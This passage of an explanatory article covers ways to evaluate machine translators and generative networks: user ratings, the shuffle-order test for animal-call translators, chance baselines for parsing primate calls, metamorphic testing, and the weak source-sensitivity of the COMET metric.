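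The English speakers rated each translation on a five-point scale for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it, first without knowing how the exchange had gone and again after learning how well the other person had understood them. The average rating fell from 4.06 to 3.87 among white Americans and from 3.76 to 3.35 among Hindi speakers. People who couldn't read a translation therefore tended to trust it too much, and ratings fell further among those who got worse translations. By the second rating, the speakers considered only about half of the 1,738 translations usable.

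The share of questions answered correctly predicted these final ratings much better than standard quality scores did. The study's design explains some of that link, because the speakers knew the results before they gave the ratings. Still, the questions measure something users care about, and a wrong answer points to the part of the message that was conveyed incorrectly. The method misses any error that no question covers, as does software that checks a summary by asking questions.

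Other researchers replace the people with language models. Haznitrama and Oh have simulated users reply to translated messages, and score both each turn and the whole conversation, since an early misunderstanding may not cause trouble until later. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) has players in two language groups communicate through translation during a game, and compares this with games in which everyone uses one language, nobody sends messages, or the messages are random. If players did as well with random messages, their success would not be evidence that the translations were good. If they also did badly when everyone used one language, the translator might not be at fault.

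*Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) calls such tests the most direct measure of machine interpreting, but also costly and hard to standardise. They can also miss errors that a knowledgeable listener corrects. For example, a pharmacist who knows the usual dose of a medicine may correct a wrong dose in the translation that another listener may not catch.

### Translators for animals

Nobody is bilingual in English and the calls of sperm whales, so a team review is impossible. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) analysed when such translation could work without paired examples. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a way to test a translator by looking only at its English:

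1. Divide a recorded exchange into turns, and translate each turn separately, without access to the others.
2. Put the translated turns in a random order.
3. Ask a language model whether the original or the shuffled order makes more sense.
4. Repeat with ten random orders, showing each pair twice with the positions reversed. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins.

If one whale proposes a dive and another replies that they have just surfaced, a good translation should make more sense in the original order than in a different one. A translator that invents every turn should score about 0.5, because its turns have no reason to fit together in any particular order. Judging fluency alone would not expose the invention, since each sentence may be good English.

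A score of 0.5 doesn't prove that a translator is bad. If cows mostly repeat calls meaning "I'm here, where are you?", even a perfect translation will read equally well in any order. A higher score shows that the output depends on the input, but it is weak evidence that the meaning is right. A translator that consistently turned calls about food into sentences about danger, and calls about eating into sentences about fleeing, would produce a coherent story in the right order with the wrong meaning throughout. A translator could also pass by rendering the calls that usually open an exchange as "hello" and those that close it as "goodbye", and inventing everything in between.

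Paradise and colleagues tried the test on human languages with little training data and on ten artificial languages, where they had correct translations for comparison. They used fifteen language models as translators, and the shuffle scores correlated highly with scores based on the correct translations. This supports using the test to rank translators, but it is weaker evidence that the test would work for whales because, as the researchers recognise, human languages don't reproduce the gap between human and animal communication. GPT-5 also both created the artificial languages and judged the order, which may have made the judging easier.

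They also ask whether scientists need to play sounds back to the animals, which can disturb them. If recording an exchange costs 1/2,400 as much as a playback experiment, then under their assumptions a translator learned from recordings on a quarter of the budget would have an error score at most about 0.05 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best one found by experiment. The proof holds for any error score that can be calculated from the translation and the recorded circumstances, so it does not establish that the score measures meaning.

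Finding which calls belong together is a more modest aim. A dependency parser links the words of a sentence into a tree, for example by connecting an adjective to its noun. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, argue that one can put a lower limit on a parser's accuracy with other primates even though nobody knows the correct trees. A sequence of n calls has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, and a tree uses n − 1 of them. A tree chosen at random therefore contains any given correct link with probability

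$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2}{n}$$

A parser that links calls at random can't be wrong when a sequence has only two calls, because only one link is possible. With three calls, it gets two-thirds of the links right on average, and with four, half. Primates mostly produce short sequences, so random choice averages 51 per cent accuracy for geladas, a kind of monkey, and more than 79 per cent for chimpanzees, compared with about 13 per cent for human sentences. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues conclude that any parser that improves on chance must be fairly accurate with these primates.

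The arithmetic is right, but the figure is high mostly because the task is easy. Without sequences of one or two calls, it falls to 41 per cent for geladas and to somewhat over 56 per cent for chimpanzees. One also has to assume that the parser beats chance, which a test would normally establish, and that each sequence has exactly one correct tree. The second assumption is reasonable for sentences because they follow human grammar, but a chimpanzee's calls may have no such structure.

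### Changing the input and predicting the change

The shuffled-order test requires knowing only what should happen to a good translation when its order changes, not what a whale meant. Software testers widely use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program for calculating sines gives the same answer for 1.2 and π − 1.2. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

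Take a network F that generates a CT image from an MR scan x. Let T move an image ten pixels to the right, with enough empty space around the head to keep all of it in view. The CT image should move with the scan:

$$F(T(x)) = T(F(x))$$

To check this, the tester generates one CT image from the original scan and another from the shifted scan, moves the second back by ten pixels and subtracts it from the first. Suppose the network has learned to draw a small calcium deposit at column 120 of every image. Moving the second image back puts its deposit at column 110, while the first image's deposit stays at column 120. The real anatomy cancels in the subtraction, but the false deposit leaves spots at both columns, so the tester can find it without a real CT.

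If the network instead always draws the deposit just left of the brain's midline, the deposit moves with the head and the test misses the error. It would also miss a network that swaps the labels for tree and building. The tester therefore needs several relations that different errors would break. For example, brightening the whole MR scan should leave the CT image unchanged, while adding a tumour to the scan should add one to the CT image, as in the spike-and-recovery test described earlier. The relations also have to be right. Flipping a chest scan from left to right puts the heart on the wrong side, and a network that was never trained on such scans might fail for that reason alone.

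*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) applied the method to text. It replaced one word in a sentence with another of the same kind, translated both versions, and reported cases where the grammatical structure of the translation changed a lot. From 200 English sentences, it found 64 faulty translations by Google's system and 70 by Microsoft's. About three in ten of the top reports were false alarms, since a good translation sometimes needs a different structure to fit the new word.

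The same reasoning can be used to test a measure of faithfulness. COMET, a widely used metric, scores a machine translation using the original sentence and a human translation. Gain and colleagues took good machine translations and replaced the original with an unrelated sentence. The score should have fallen sharply, because the translation no longer matched its source. For German to English, it fell only from 0.890 to 0.846. When they kept the original and replaced the human translation instead, the score fell to 0.428, although the machine translation was still correct. Replacing the human translation had the larger effect in 99.54 per cent of the examples they analysed.

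A likely reason is that the original and the human translation nearly always agree in COMET's training data, so the network got little training on which to follow when they conflict. A high score therefore shows mainly that the output resembles the human translation. Users without a human translation have to rely on scores that compare the output directly with the source. They can test those scores in the same way, by pairing each output with the wrong source and measuring how far the score falls.
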